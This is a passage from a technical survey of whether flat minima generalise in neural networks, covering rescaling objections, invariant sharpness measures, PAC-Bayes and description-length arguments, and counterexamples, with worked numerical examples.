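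Take a network with two inputs and one hidden unit, $f = v\,\text{ReLU}(u_1x_1 + u_2x_2)$. It has two training examples, $(1, 0)$ with target 1 and $(0, 1)$ with target 2, and the loss is half the squared error, averaged over both. The weights $u = (1, 2)$ and $v = 1$ fit exactly, and so do $u = (\alpha, 2\alpha)$ and $v = 1/\alpha$. The Hessian has two non-zero eigenvalues:

$$\frac{1}{2\alpha^2} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{2\alpha^2} + \frac{5\alpha^2}{2}$$

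All three columns below describe the same function.

| Measure | $\alpha = 0.1$ | $\alpha = 1$ | $\alpha = 10$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hessian trace | 100.0 | 3.5 | 250.0 |
| Largest eigenvalue | 50.0 | 3.0 | 250.0 |
| Soft rank, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 2.00 | 1.98 | 1.33 |
| Adaptive sharpness, $\sum_i w_i^2 H_{ii}$ | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Fisher–Rao norm, squared | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Relative flatness, second layer | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

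The third column is the sharpest by trace but the flattest by soft rank, because only one of its directions has curvature well above $\lambda$.

The worst-case rise in loss has the same problem. At $\alpha = 1$, the largest rise within a distance of 0.1 is about 0.015. At $\alpha = 0.045$, the first-layer weights have a length of about 0.1, so a step of that size can set them to zero. The network then outputs zero for every input, and the loss rises by 1.25. An older definition of flatness is the volume of the low-loss region around a minimum. Dinh and colleagues prove that this volume is infinite at every minimum of a ReLU network with one hidden layer, provided neither layer's weights are all zero, so it cannot rank those minima.

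They could not find a similar problem for the worst-case rise within a random subspace, but in the example above rescaling breaks that measure too. Almost every random subspace includes steps that change the first-layer weights, and a second-layer weight of $1/\alpha$ magnifies their effect without limit as $\alpha$ shrinks. Rescaling also breaks the average rise along random rays, because for short steps it is proportional to the trace.

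Dinh and colleagues also make a more general argument that does not require ReLU units. Any change of coordinates in weight space changes the curvature. For example, weight normalisation writes a weight vector as $s\,v/\|v\|$, where $s$ and $v$ are trained. Multiplying $v$ by 10 does not change the function but divides the curvature along $v$ by 100. The input Jacobian similarly depends on the units of the input. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, $J_x$ is 255 times smaller.

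### How far the objection reaches

The argument proves that a network can generalise well at an arbitrarily sharp minimum, so a small Hessian trace is not necessary for generalisation. The trace may still be informative at the minima that training reaches. Dinh and colleagues conclude only that flatness needs a more careful definition, tied to a particular choice of weights and inputs.

Rescaling can make the trace arbitrarily large, but it can only reduce it to a certain minimum. In the example, the trace is $1/\alpha^2 + 2.5\alpha^2$, which is never below $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.16$. A large trace may therefore mean only that the weights are unbalanced, while a small trace guarantees that the function's minimum trace over all rescalings is also small.

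The floor depends on what the network computes. Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, derive it for deep linear networks. With two layers, $k$ outputs and overall matrix $M$, it is

$$2\sqrt{k\,\mathbb{E}\|x\|^2}\; \sum_i \sigma_i$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of $M\Sigma_x^{1/2}$ and $\Sigma_x = \mathbb{E}[xx^\top]$. The example's hidden unit is active on both training inputs, so the formula applies there and gives 3.16. For a given $M$, the only freedom left is to be sharper than this.

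### Which rescalings training reaches

Nobody multiplies a layer by 1,000 after training, and layers that start balanced tend to stay balanced. In *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, Du, Hu and Lee (2018) proved that they stay balanced under gradient descent with infinitesimal steps. In the example, the layers are balanced when $\|u\|^2 = v^2$, and the trace is then 3.35, only 6 per cent above the floor.

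Weight decay has the same effect, since among all copies of a function, the one with the smallest weights has the lowest penalty. Part of Shoham and colleagues' reply to Dinh and colleagues is that rescaling changes the weight decay term even if it leaves the training loss unchanged. A large learning rate also helps, because very sharp minima are unstable under stochastic gradient descent.

*Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ziyin, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that gradient noise also moves the weights along the orbit. Except in special cases, each orbit has a single resting point, which doesn't depend on the starting weights and where the noise in the different layers balances. The main exception is interpolation, where the gradient noise vanishes and the movement stops.

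But the minimum where training settles need not be flat. Xu and colleagues assume that stochastic gradient descent with a small learning rate settles at the minimum with the smallest gradient fluctuations, which they find exactly for deep linear networks. Suppose a two-layer network learns to copy two independent inputs of variance 1 to two outputs. If the labels for both outputs are equally noisy, training selects the flattest solution, which has a Hessian trace of 8. If the noise variance is 1 on one output and 0.01 on the other, their formula gives a trace of 18.7, and lowering the 0.01 to 0.0001 raises the trace to 146. The network computes the same function in all three cases. This is compatible with the earlier result that label noise flattens minima, because that result assumed equal noise on every output.

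The effect extends beyond linear networks. Xu and colleagues found that several kinds of network, including transformers, became sharper as the label noise became more uneven. *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025) shows that paths along which the loss never rises connect every minimum of such networks to arbitrarily sharp minima, and concludes that stochastic gradient descent isn't inherently biased toward flat minima.

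Training can also make a solution look flatter when the function is no better. If a normalisation layer follows some weights, multiplying those weights by any positive number leaves the output unchanged. Ziyin and colleagues show that gradient noise makes such weights grow steadily unless weight decay holds them back. Doubling the weights divides their curvature by four, so the trace can fall during training.

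So the reply works best for comparing networks that share an architecture, initialisation, weight decay and label noise. Studies of flatness often compare networks trained in different setups, and the reply is weak for those comparisons.

### Measures that ignore scale

A scale-invariant measure avoids the problem of layer rescaling. *Positively Scale-Invariant Flatness of ReLU Neural Networks* (2019) introduced an early one, along with a PAC-Bayes bound on the average error of a network with randomly perturbed weights. Relative flatness has had the most follow-up work. For example, *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (Taleghani, Mohammadi and Marchetti, 2026) adapts it to convolutional layers and derives an exact formula for the Hessian trace it needs, so the trace doesn't have to be estimated by random sampling.

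Each of these measures handles only some of the symmetries, however. Relative flatness can still change if we rescale single units in the layer that supplies the features. Suppose two units each output 1, and a single output adds them with weights of 1. For halved squared loss the relative flatness is $\|W\|^2\|\phi\|^2 = 4$. If the first unit outputs 10 instead and its outgoing weight is 0.1, the function is the same but the measure is 102. Petzka and colleagues fix this by dividing each feature by its spread over the data. (Their theorem says to use the variance, but only the standard deviation cancels the rescaling.)

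Adaptive sharpness can change under rotations that leave the network's function unchanged. In a two-layer linear network, we can rotate the hidden units and undo the rotation in the next layer. If both layers have weights $(1, 0)$ and the input is 1, then $\sum_i w_i^2 H_{ii} = 2$ for halved squared loss at interpolation. A rotation by 45 degrees turns both layers into $(0.71, 0.71)$ and reduces the sum to 1, while the trace of the Hessian stays at 2. The query and key matrices in a transformer have the same kind of symmetry, so this matters for current networks.

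Confidence is a separate problem from rescaling, because changing a classifier's confidence changes its function. Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that adaptive sharpness falls towards zero if the scores of a classifier that already fits its training data keep increasing. They therefore also measure sharpness after dividing each image's scores by their standard deviation across classes. The Fisher–Rao norm has a similar weakness. In a two-class network, raising the score gap from 1 to 10 reduces an example's contribution to the squared norm by a factor of about 43.

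An invariant measure may still fail to predict generalisation. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, found that regularised networks were often sharper than unregularised ones by the Fisher–Rao norm and relative flatness, yet generalised better. (Their printed formula for the Fisher–Rao norm omits a square, so their values may not match Liang and colleagues' definition.)

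### A proxy that is not a function of the network

Relative flatness is expensive to compute for a large network, so some researchers use an upper bound on its value for the last layer. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, shows that this shortcut reintroduces the problem that relative flatness was meant to solve. For one example with features $h$, last-layer weights $W$ and predicted probabilities $p$, the exact value and the proxy are

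$$\|h\|^2\, \text{tr}\big(W^\top [\text{diag}(p) - pp^\top]\, W\big) \;\le\; \|W\|_F^2\, \|h\|^2\, (1 - \|p\|^2)$$

Adding the same vector to every row of $W$ changes all the scores by the same amount, so the softmax and the exact value on the left side stay the same, but the proxy on the right side can grow without limit. With two classes, one feature equal to 1 and weights $(1, -1)$, both sides are 0.42. With weights $(11, 9)$, the probabilities are the same and the exact value is still 0.42, but the proxy is 42.4.

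Opazo repairs this by subtracting the average row from every row, which gives the smallest value the proxy can take for that function. The repaired proxy is still loose, and was more than 100 times the exact value in networks trained on modular addition.

Opazo then examined two uses of the proxy. Walter and colleagues had turned it into a certificate of robustness, a guarantee that the loss stays nearly constant within some distance of an input. Opazo's counterexample has three training examples with the same input, two labelled 1 and one labelled 0. At the minimum, their gradients average to zero, but none is zero individually. The certificate omits these gradients and underestimates how much a small change of input raises the loss on one example, by a factor of more than 210. This error is separate from the symmetry problem and would remain after the repair.

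Han and colleagues had also added the proxy to the training loss to test whether flatness causes generalisation. Opazo made 45 pairs of networks with identical predictions, shifting the last layer of one network in each pair so that its proxy was 100 times larger. After one training step with the proxy in the loss, the predictions differed in all 45 pairs. In five image classifiers trained end to end, the largest difference in a predicted probability was at least 0.99. With the repaired proxy, the predictions in each pair still matched to within rounding error.

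A hundredfold shift is artificial. In ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, the proxy started only 10 to 12 per cent above its repaired value, and weight decay brought the two closer together. But the proxy can rise much further when training rewards sharpness, as Han and colleagues' intervention did. Each step then multiplies the average row by a number greater than 1, so the proxy rises even though this part of the weights has no effect on predictions. In Opazo's longer CIFAR-10 runs, rewarding the proxy reduced accuracy by 10.6 percentage points on average, and accuracy recovered once the reward was removed. The runs did not establish whether relative flatness itself is necessary for generalisation.

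### Measuring after removing the symmetry

Opazo's repair is an example of a more general approach, which is to measure each function's sharpness at the flattest parameter setting that computes it. For rescaling in a ReLU network, this calculation is manageable because, at a minimum of the loss, the trace is a sum of non-negative terms, each multiplied by powers of the units' scales. Such a sum is convex in the logarithms of the scales, so a standard optimiser can find its lowest value.

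Rescaling doesn't affect the result, but the general argument about coordinates still applies. For instance, subtracting the average row finds the flattest copy only because we measure the size of $W$ by its squared entries. Miyagawa's version of the trace, which treats all rescaled copies as one point, likewise depends on how we define distance between those points. Two weight settings can also compute the same function without any known symmetry connecting them. Removing symmetries therefore makes comparisons fairer, but it cannot establish which measure should predict generalisation.

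### Predictor and penalty

The objection is strong when flatness is used to predict which of two networks generalises better. A difference in trace may come entirely from the scale of the weights. Earlier evidence shows that this happens in practice, since sharpness in pretrained vision transformers was related to input sensitivity only after correcting for scale. Comparing the flatness of networks trained in different ways therefore requires a measure that is invariant to rescaling and a control for confidence.

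The objection is much weaker against a penalty that makes training prefer flatness, such as consistency under small weight noise. The training loss is the same for all rescaled copies of a network, so a network at the minimum of the combined loss must be the flattest copy of its function. Let $T(w)$ be the average of $\|J_w\|_F^2$ over the data, and $T_{\min}(f)$ its floor over all weights that compute $f$. Then

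$$\min_w\, [L(w) + \lambda T(w)] = \min_f\, [L(f) + \lambda T_{\min}(f)]$$

The sharp copies that Dinh and colleagues describe do exist, but the penalty steers training away from them. Some of the flattening will still come from rebalancing weights between layers, which leaves the network's function unchanged. *FAM* (2023) avoids much of this by using relative flatness as the penalty.

The equation describes the minimum, but training takes finite steps and may stop elsewhere. Two copies of the same function can also receive different updates during training, as in Opazo's experiment. When the copies differ only by rescaling, this also happens under ordinary gradient descent without a penalty, so the problem is not specific to flatness penalties.

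Normalisation layers are a more serious exception. The weights before them can reduce their part of the penalty towards zero by growing, so the penalty constrains the function through those weights only if something such as weight decay limits their size. The problem is worse in experiments that push networks towards sharp minima, because sharpness has no upper limit and training can increase it without changing the function. If such a network generalises as well as before, training may have only unbalanced its weights.

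## Arguments that flat minima generalise, and counterexamples

Rescaling shows that sharp minima can generalise well, but a sharpness penalty relies only on flat minima generalising well. The oldest argument that they do is based on the number of bits needed to write down a network's weights.

### Fewer bits for a flat minimum

The minimum description length principle defines the best model as the one that, together with its errors, takes the fewest bits to describe. Hinton and van Camp applied this principle to neural networks in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (1993), and Hochreiter and Schmidhuber connected it to flatness in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima* (1994) and *Flat Minima* (1997). Weights in a flat region take fewer bits to describe because we can round them coarsely without raising the error much.

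Suppose a weight lies between −8 and 8, and the loss tolerates an error of ±1/4 in it. The weight then has 32 distinguishable values, so specifying it takes 5 bits. If the curvature is 16 times larger, the tolerance shrinks to ±1/16 and the weight takes 7 bits. In general, a weight with range $R$ and tolerance $\pm\Delta_i$ takes $\log_2(R/2\Delta_i)$ bits, and $\Delta_i$ is inversely proportional to the square root of the curvature.

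So the number of bits depends on the sum of the logarithms of the curvatures, whereas the Hessian trace is the sum of the curvatures. Two weights with curvatures 1 and 1 take as many bits as two with curvatures 10 and 0.1, but the traces are 2 and 10.1. For a network with one output, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's penalty is $\sum_i \ln |\partial f/\partial w_i|$ plus a constant. It uses the same derivatives as $\|J_w\|_F^2$, but because of the logarithm, it falls sharply as a weight becomes completely irrelevant.

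They trained networks to classify 200 points in the plane, with noisy inputs and some wrong labels. The class depended on only one coordinate. The lowest possible error was 9.27 per cent. Over ten runs, ordinary training exceeded this minimum by an average of 1.2 percentage points, and the new method by 0.1. The new method's pruning left one working hidden unit, connected only to the relevant coordinate. The improvement may therefore come more from having fewer active weights than from flatness as measured by the trace.

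The argument also leaves out the range $R$. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber count only the precision of the weights and present not needing a carefully chosen prior distribution as an advantage. But at the same precision, a weight of 1,000 takes more digits than a weight of 1, and any code for the weights implies some prior.

### The PAC-Bayes bound

PAC-Bayes bounds make the prior explicit. They apply to a random network whose weights come from a distribution $Q$, which may depend on the training data. A second distribution $P$, the prior, must be fixed before seeing the data. Hu and Hodgkinson (2026), in *A Regularization-Sharpness Tradeoff for Linear Interpolators*, give a standard version. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the $n$ training examples,

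$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}\,L_{\text{population}} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{Q}\,L_{\text{train}} + \frac{\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \ln(1/\delta) + s^2/2}{\sqrt n}$$

where $s^2$ limits how widely the loss varies between examples. For a loss between 0 and 1 we can take $s^2 = 1/4$.

To bring in flatness, let $Q$ be the trained weights $w$ plus Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ on each weight. The first term on the right is then the expected training loss under weight noise. At a minimum it is about $L_{\text{train}}(w) + \tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\text{tr}\,H$, by the expansion already used for the average rise. *Normalized Flat Minima* (2019) uses this step to connect PAC-Bayes bounds with the trace. If $P$ has the same noise around a reference point $w_0$, such as the initial weights, the KL divergence is $D^2/2\sigma^2$, where $D = \|w - w_0\|$. Altogether,

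$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}\,L_{\text{population}} \;\lesssim\; L_{\text{train}}(w) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\text{tr}\,H + \frac{1}{\sqrt n}\left(\frac{D^2}{2\sigma^2} + \ln\frac1\delta + \frac{s^2}{2}\right)$$

The distance term measures how far training moved the weights from $w_0$, in units of the noise they tolerate. It is another form of the description length, since the KL divergence is exactly $\sum_i \ln(R/2\Delta_i)$ when $Q$ is uniform on Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's box and $P$ is uniform on a cube with edges of length $R$.

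More noise raises the sharpness term and lowers the distance term. The best compromise is $\sigma^2 = D/(n^{1/4}\sqrt{\text{tr}\,H})$, at which the two terms are equal and add up to $D\sqrt{\text{tr}\,H}/n^{1/4}$. (Strictly, $\sigma$ must not depend on the data either, but we can fix a short list of values in advance and pay a small extra cost for choosing among them.)

Take three networks with no training error, $n = 10{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, and assume the quadratic approximation holds. The constant terms add 0.03.

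| Trace | Distance $D$ | Best $\sigma^2$ | Sharpness term | Distance term | Bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.03 |
| 1 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.63 |

The second bound is useless, since the loss can't exceed 1. The third network is the flattest, but its weights moved further than the first network's, so its bound is worse.

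For real networks, the distance term usually makes the bound too large to be useful. With 50,000 training examples, the bound is below 1 only if the KL divergence is below about 220, or 320 bits for the whole network. The "linear" PAC-Bayes bound is tighter when the training loss is near zero. One form of it doubles the expected training loss and replaces the fraction by $2[\text{KL} + \ln(1/\delta)]/n$, which raises the limit to about 36,000 bits, still very little for millions of weights. *Noise Stability Optimization for Finding Flat Minima* (2023) starts from the linear bound and reports a trace-based bound on the same scale as measured generalisation gaps. This result is for fine-tuning, where the pretrained network can serve as $w_0$ and the weights need not move far.

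The bound also applies to the noisy networks rather than to the trained one. It carries over to the trained network only if adding the noise does not lower the population loss. This is plausible for a network that already does well on new data, but the proof does not guarantee it.

### Where the flattest solution is a good one

In some models we can say exactly which function the flattest solution computes. Suppose we know three of the four entries of a 2-by-2 matrix, and all three are 1. Model the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ as a product $l_i \cdot r_j$ of two trainable vectors, and use half the squared error, summed over the known entries. At a perfect fit,

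$$\text{tr}\,H = \sum_{\text{known } (i,j)} \big(\|l_i\|^2 + \|r_j\|^2\big) \;\ge\; \sum_{\text{known } (i,j)} 2\, l_i \cdot r_j = 6$$

Equality requires $l_i = r_j$ for every known entry. If the missing entry is the one in the second row and second column, this makes all four vectors equal, so the missing entry is 1 in the flattest solution. The completed matrix has rank one. The matrix with the smallest Frobenius norm would have 0 there instead.

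This works only if the known entries overlap. If we know only the two diagonal entries, the flattest solutions have $l_1 = r_1$ and $l_2 = r_2$, but the angle between $l_1$ and $l_2$ can take any value, so the missing entries can be anything from −1 to 1.

Ding, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues (2022), in *Flat minima generalize for low-rank matrix recovery*, proved results of this kind for large matrices. They measure flatness by a version of the trace that corrects for differences in size between the matrix's two factors. The flattest factorisation minimises a nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) after rescaling the matrix's rows and columns according to the measurements. For random Gaussian measurements of a matrix with rank $r$ and longer side $d$, the flattest solutions recover the matrix exactly once the number of measurements exceeds a constant times $rd$. A similar result holds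 for one-hidden-layer networks with squared activations and fixed output weights. For a matrix with randomly missing entries, Ding and colleagues prove only approximate recovery, though their simulations suggest that recovery is exact.

Gatmiry, Reddi and colleagues (2023), in *The Inductive Bias of Flatness Regularization for Deep Matrix Factorization*, extended the analysis to products of $L$ matrices. They assume a restricted isometry property, which means that the average squared measurement of any low-rank matrix is close to its squared Frobenius norm. Among all ways of writing a $d_L \times d_0$ matrix $M$ as such a product, the lowest trace is then approximately

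$$L\,(d_0 d_L)^{1/L}\, \|M\|_*^{\,2(L-1)/L}$$

where $\|M\|_*$ is the nuclear norm. (This is for the halved loss. The paper states it for the unhalved loss, whose trace is twice as large.) At any depth from two upwards, the flattest solution therefore has nearly the smallest nuclear norm that fits the data. For a 100-by-100 matrix of rank one and 2,000 Gaussian measurements, the solution with the smallest Frobenius norm has an expected squared error of 80 per cent of the matrix's squared norm. The number of measurements that the flattest solution needs grows with $d_0 + d_L$ rather than with $d_0 d_L$.

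The proofs rely on the true matrix having low rank and on every measurement mixing many entries. If the missing entry in the small example were 0, the true matrix would have full rank and the flattest solution would be wrong.

A deep linear network lacks the second property when it has fewer training examples than input dimensions. Mulayoff and Michaeli (2020), in *Unique Properties of Flat Minima in Deep Networks*, point out that the loss then does not depend on how the first layer acts outside the span of the training inputs. Solutions that differ only in this respect have identical loss landscapes around them, so flatness cannot be used to pick the better function. If the inputs span the space, only one linear function minimises the squared loss, and flatness can only distinguish between sets of weights that compute it.

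Mulayoff and Michaeli prove that the flattest of these networks are nearly balanced. They measure sharpness by the largest eigenvalue and assume uncorrelated inputs of equal variance. If the whole network of $m$ layers stretches the most amplified input by a factor $g$, then in the flattest networks the first $k$ layers stretch that input by exactly $g^{k/m}$ and stretch no input by more than $\sqrt{m}\,g^{k/m}$. This balance helps keep training stable at a large learning rate, but it has no bearing on generalisation.

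### Flattest networks that memorise

In *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, Wen, Li and Ma (2023) showed that a small change in architecture can reverse the conclusion. Their inputs were lists of $d$ numbers, each 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the label was the product of the first two. They trained two-layer ReLU networks with squared loss and compared the solutions with the lowest Hessian trace.

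If the hidden units have no bias (a trainable constant added to each unit's input), all the flattest solutions generalise, with an error of order $d/n$ up to logarithms. A unit without a bias is active on one side of a plane through the origin, so it responds to about half of all inputs. Its weights add to the curvature at every training example on that side, so a low trace limits the total size of the weights.

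With a bias, a hidden unit can separate one corner of the input cube from the rest. Wen and colleagues construct a network with one hidden unit per training example. Each unit is active only at its own example, and its output weight gives the right label. The network fits the training data perfectly but outputs 0 on every unseen input, so it gets them all wrong.

This network is as flat as any solution can be. Let $x'$ be the input with a 1 appended for the bias, $h$ the vector of hidden outputs, and $v$ the output weights of the active units. At each training example,

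$$\|\nabla_w f\|^2 = \|v\|^2\|x'\|^2 + \|h\|^2 \;\ge\; 2\|x'\|\,|v \cdot h| = 2\sqrt{d+1}$$

since $v \cdot h$ is the label, $\pm 1$. Any network reaches this minimum if its layers balance at every example, and the memorising network does. So does a good network with four hidden units, one for each combination of signs of the first two inputs. (The paper gives the size of this network's weights as $(d^2+1)^{1/4}$, but balance requires $(d+1)^{1/4}$.) The matrix example used the same inequality, but there the known entries shared vectors, so reaching the minimum also fixed the missing entry. The memorising network shares nothing between examples.

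The distance term distinguishes the two networks. With $d = 30$ and $n = 100$, both have a trace of 11.1, but the good network's weights have a total length of 8.2, while those of a memorising network narrow enough to be inactive at every unseen input have a length of about 340. The memorising network's squared length also grows in proportion to $n$, so enlarging the training set never makes the PAC-Bayes bound useful for it.

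Unlabelled data do not help here. At an unseen input, the memorising network has $J_w = 0$ and $J_x = 0$, because all its units are off, while the good network has $\|J_w\|_F^2 = 11.1$. A consistency loss with small weight noise, averaged mostly over unlabelled inputs, would therefore favour the memorising network. Input consistency has the same weakness, because it allows thin spikes around labelled points.

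Wen and colleagues also trained networks on 100 examples with $d = 30$, using SAM with a batch size of one, for which theory predicts a low trace. Without biases, the network generalised perfectly. With biases, SAM found a much flatter solution than gradient descent with weight decay, but SAM's solution generalised much worse. The same happened with a smooth activation function, for which no one has constructed a flattest memorising network. Weight decay keeps the weights small, so its better generalisation fits the distance term.

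Normalisation changes the result again, because the four-unit solution can then be flatter than one that memorises. A simplified batch normalisation divides each unit's output by its root mean square over the training set. A unit that is active at only one example in 100 then has an output ten times the usual size at that example, so a small change in its output weight has a large effect. Once the first-layer weights are large enough to add almost nothing to the trace, memorising has a trace of at least 20, whereas the four-unit solution can reach 4. Wen and colleagues prove that nearly flattest solutions generalise in this architecture if the training set is suitably complete, and SAM generalised in practice without that condition.

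A simplified layer normalisation instead scales the vector of hidden outputs at each example to length 1. If only one unit is active for an example, it makes no difference how many other examples activate that unit, so the memorising network is again among the flattest. Yet SAM generalised almost perfectly, so something other than low sharpness must have led it to the good solution. Wen and colleagues do not identify what it was.

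### Directions that the training data never test

Flat minima can also generalise poorly in convex problems, where ordinary gradient descent has good guarantees. Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren (2026), in *Flat Minima and Generalization*, use a strict definition of flatness, in which the training loss is zero within a radius $\rho$ of the solution.

Their construction starts from an older example with $2^n$ weights for $n$ training examples. Each example $z$ is a random list of zeros and ones, and its loss is $\tfrac12\sum_i z_i w_i^2$. For any given weight $w_i$, the chance that $z_i$ is zero in every training example is $2^{-n}$, so with $2^n$ weights there is a probability of about 63 per cent that at least one such weight exists. Setting that weight to 1 and the rest to 0 gives zero loss on the training set but a positive loss on half of all new examples.

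To make this bad solution flat, Schliserman and colleagues add one more weight $u$, which every example tests, and subtract $\rho$ from the length before squaring:

$$\ell(w, u; z) = \frac12 \max\Big(0,\; \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i z_i w_i^2 + u^2} - \rho\Big)^2$$

The training loss is now zero everywhere within $\rho$ of the bad solution. If $\rho = 0.1$, the average loss on new examples is about 0.20. The point with $u = \rho$ and all other weights zero is a sharp minimum, since the training loss rises as soon as $u$ grows, but its loss on new examples is also zero. So in this problem a sharp minimum can generalise better than a flat one. Other flat minima, such as the origin, also have zero loss on new examples, so the example shows only that flatness is not sufficient for generalisation.

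Schliserman and colleagues prove that an algorithm that seeks flatness can end up at a flat minimum that generalises badly. They show this first for gradient descent on the worst loss within a radius $r$. In a simplified version, each $z_i$ is $1$ or $-1$, and the loss grows only when $w_i$ has the same sign as $z_i$. Some weight has $z_i = 1$ in every training example, so the worst nearby point is in its positive direction. The algorithm steps away from that point and makes the weight negative, which no training example penalises but half of all new examples do. One such step does little harm, so the full construction repeats the problem in $T$ separate sets of weights, one for each step. After $T$ steps with learning rate $\eta$, the population loss is at least of order $\eta^2(r-\rho)^2T$, which can be a constant even though the training loss is flat around the solution.

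SAM needs a different construction because it estimates the worst point from the gradient, which is zero at the starting point of the first construction. Schliserman and colleagues add a tiny slope. SAM moves a fixed distance $r$ up the gradient however small the gradient is, so the tiny slope produces a full-sized perturbation. Further terms in the loss then pass the effect from one set of weights to the next. SAM can also end at a sharp minimum when a flat one exists.

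These counterexamples are extreme worst cases. They need a number of weights exponential in the number of training examples, so 100 examples would take about $10^{30}$ weights. The algorithms must also search a radius larger than the true flat radius. The proofs rule out a general theorem, but they are weak evidence about image classifiers.

### Small weights against low sharpness

The distance term suggests looking for weights that are both small and flat, but the two aims can conflict. In *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability*, Matveev, Fojtik and colleagues (2026) trained networks from the same small initial weights, using full-batch gradient descent at many learning rates. Below a critical learning rate, the final weight norm and sharpness (the largest Hessian eigenvalue) hardly changed with the learning rate. Above it, sharpness fell roughly as $2/\eta$, the stability limit, while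 the weight norm grew.

Test error did not follow either quantity consistently. On 5,000 MNIST images with squared loss, it was lowest at an intermediate learning rate. This pattern was weaker on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy and absent on CIFAR-10 with squared loss. The solutions with the smallest norm never had the lowest test error.

Matveev and colleagues analyse a simple model that shows the conflict, $f(x) = \sum_i w_i^2 x_i$ with a single training example. Suppose the example has two coordinates, $x = (1, 2)$, and the true function is $x_1 + x_2$, so the label is 3. The sharpness at a perfect fit is $4\sum_i w_i^2 x_i^2$, which is also the trace of the Hessian. The last column gives the expected squared error on new standard Gaussian inputs.

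| Solution | $(w_1^2, w_2^2)$ | Squared norm | Sharpness | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smallest norm | (0, 1.5) | 1.5 | 24 | 1.25 |
| True function | (1, 1) | 2 | 20 | 0 |
| Flattest | (3, 0) | 3 | 12 | 5 |

The smallest-norm solution uses only the larger input, since a given output then takes less weight. The flattest solution uses only the smaller input, because changing a weight has less effect there. The true function is in between. If gradient descent reached the smallest-norm solution that is stable at its learning rate, $\eta = 0.1$ would give exactly the true function, since it excludes sharpness above 20. This is a coincidence, because another example would need a different learning rate. The PAC-Bayes bound doesn't favour the true function either, because with $w_0 = 0$ the squared norm times the sharpness is 36 at both extremes and 40 at the true function.

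Hu and Hodgkinson find a similar trade-off in linear models that fit their training data exactly. They approximate the model's marginal likelihood, the probability of the data averaged over the prior. For the solution $\theta$ with the smallest Euclidean norm and a data matrix $X$, the resulting criterion is

$$\ln \|\theta\|^2 + \frac1n \ln\det(XX^\top) - \ln n$$

where lower is better. The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues, so the second term measures sharpness by a sum of logarithms, as description length does. Doubling the scale of $X$ halves $\theta$, and the two changes cancel.

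As Hu and Hodgkinson added random features, the norm fell and the sharpness term rose. The whole criterion fell, and its rank correlation with test error was 0.80 on a dataset of facial temperatures and at least 0.98 on seven image datasets. In these models, sharper solutions generalised better because their smaller norm outweighed the sharpness. Only the number of features varied, so the near-perfect correlations are weaker evidence than they look. The trade-off also depends on which norm is minimised. For solutions with the smallest sum of absolute weights, both terms fell as features were added.

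### What has to be added to flatness

One way to defend the claim that flat minima generalise is to restrict the data. *Flatness and Generalization* (Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar, 2026) studies wide two-layer networks without biases, with Gaussian inputs and a target that depends on only a few directions in input space. It compares networks after rescaling each one's weights to make it as flat as possible without changing its function. With ReLU units, networks whose hidden units ignore the relevant directions are sharper than the flattest possible by a factor of about $\sqrt n$, because fitting the labels with irrelevant features takes large output weights. The proof treats the labels as almost independent of those features, which is doubtful since training uses the same labels to choose the features.

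Vardhan and colleagues also state that all the flattest solutions generalise if the labels have very little noise and a small network can approximate the target closely. As printed, these conditions contradict each other. They limit the approximating network's output weights so tightly that its root-mean-square output is at most half the target's, so it cannot approximate the target closely. Doubling the limit removes the contradiction, but the conditions then allow essentially only targets that a single hidden unit can compute.

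The PAC-Bayes bound needs a weaker assumption, with no condition on the shape of the data or the target. The examples must be independent draws from one source, and the loss must be bounded or nearly so. Beyond flatness, the trained weights must be close to a point fixed before training, relative to the noise they tolerate. If the training loss stays low under noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ on every weight, the condition is

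$$\frac{\|w - w_0\|^2}{2\sigma^2} \ll \sqrt n$$

or $\ll n$ with the linear bound. The noisy networks then generalise, and so does the trained one if noise does not lower its population loss.

The memorising network fails this condition because the norm of its weights is too large. The convex example fails it even though the bad solution is at distance 1 from the origin. Its loss tolerates any step of length $\rho$, but random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of the $2^n$ weights has length about $2^{n/2}\sigma$. So $\sigma$ can be at most about $2^{-n/2}\rho$, which makes the left side of the condition of order $2^n/\rho^2$.

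The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since a badly rescaled copy of a good network violates it and generalises just as well. A penalty on weight noise makes the condition easier to meet by raising the tolerable $\sigma$, but it does not directly limit the distance. Weight decay, a short training run or a pretrained starting point has to do that.

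## Experiments on flatness and generalisation

The proofs allow flat minima either to generalise or to memorise, so only experiments can show which kind ordinary training tends to find. Researchers became interested in the question because of a practical problem with batch size, the number of training examples used for each update.

### Batch size

In *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) trained six networks with batches of 256 examples, then with batches containing 10 per cent of the training set. They kept the architecture, data and optimiser fixed. They trained until the loss stopped improving and repeated each run from five random starts. To measure sharpness, they searched for the largest rise in training loss when each weight $w_i$ could move by up to $0.001(|w_i| + 1)$, and expressed it as a percentage of one plus the loss at the original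 weights. TIMIT, in the table, is a speech dataset.

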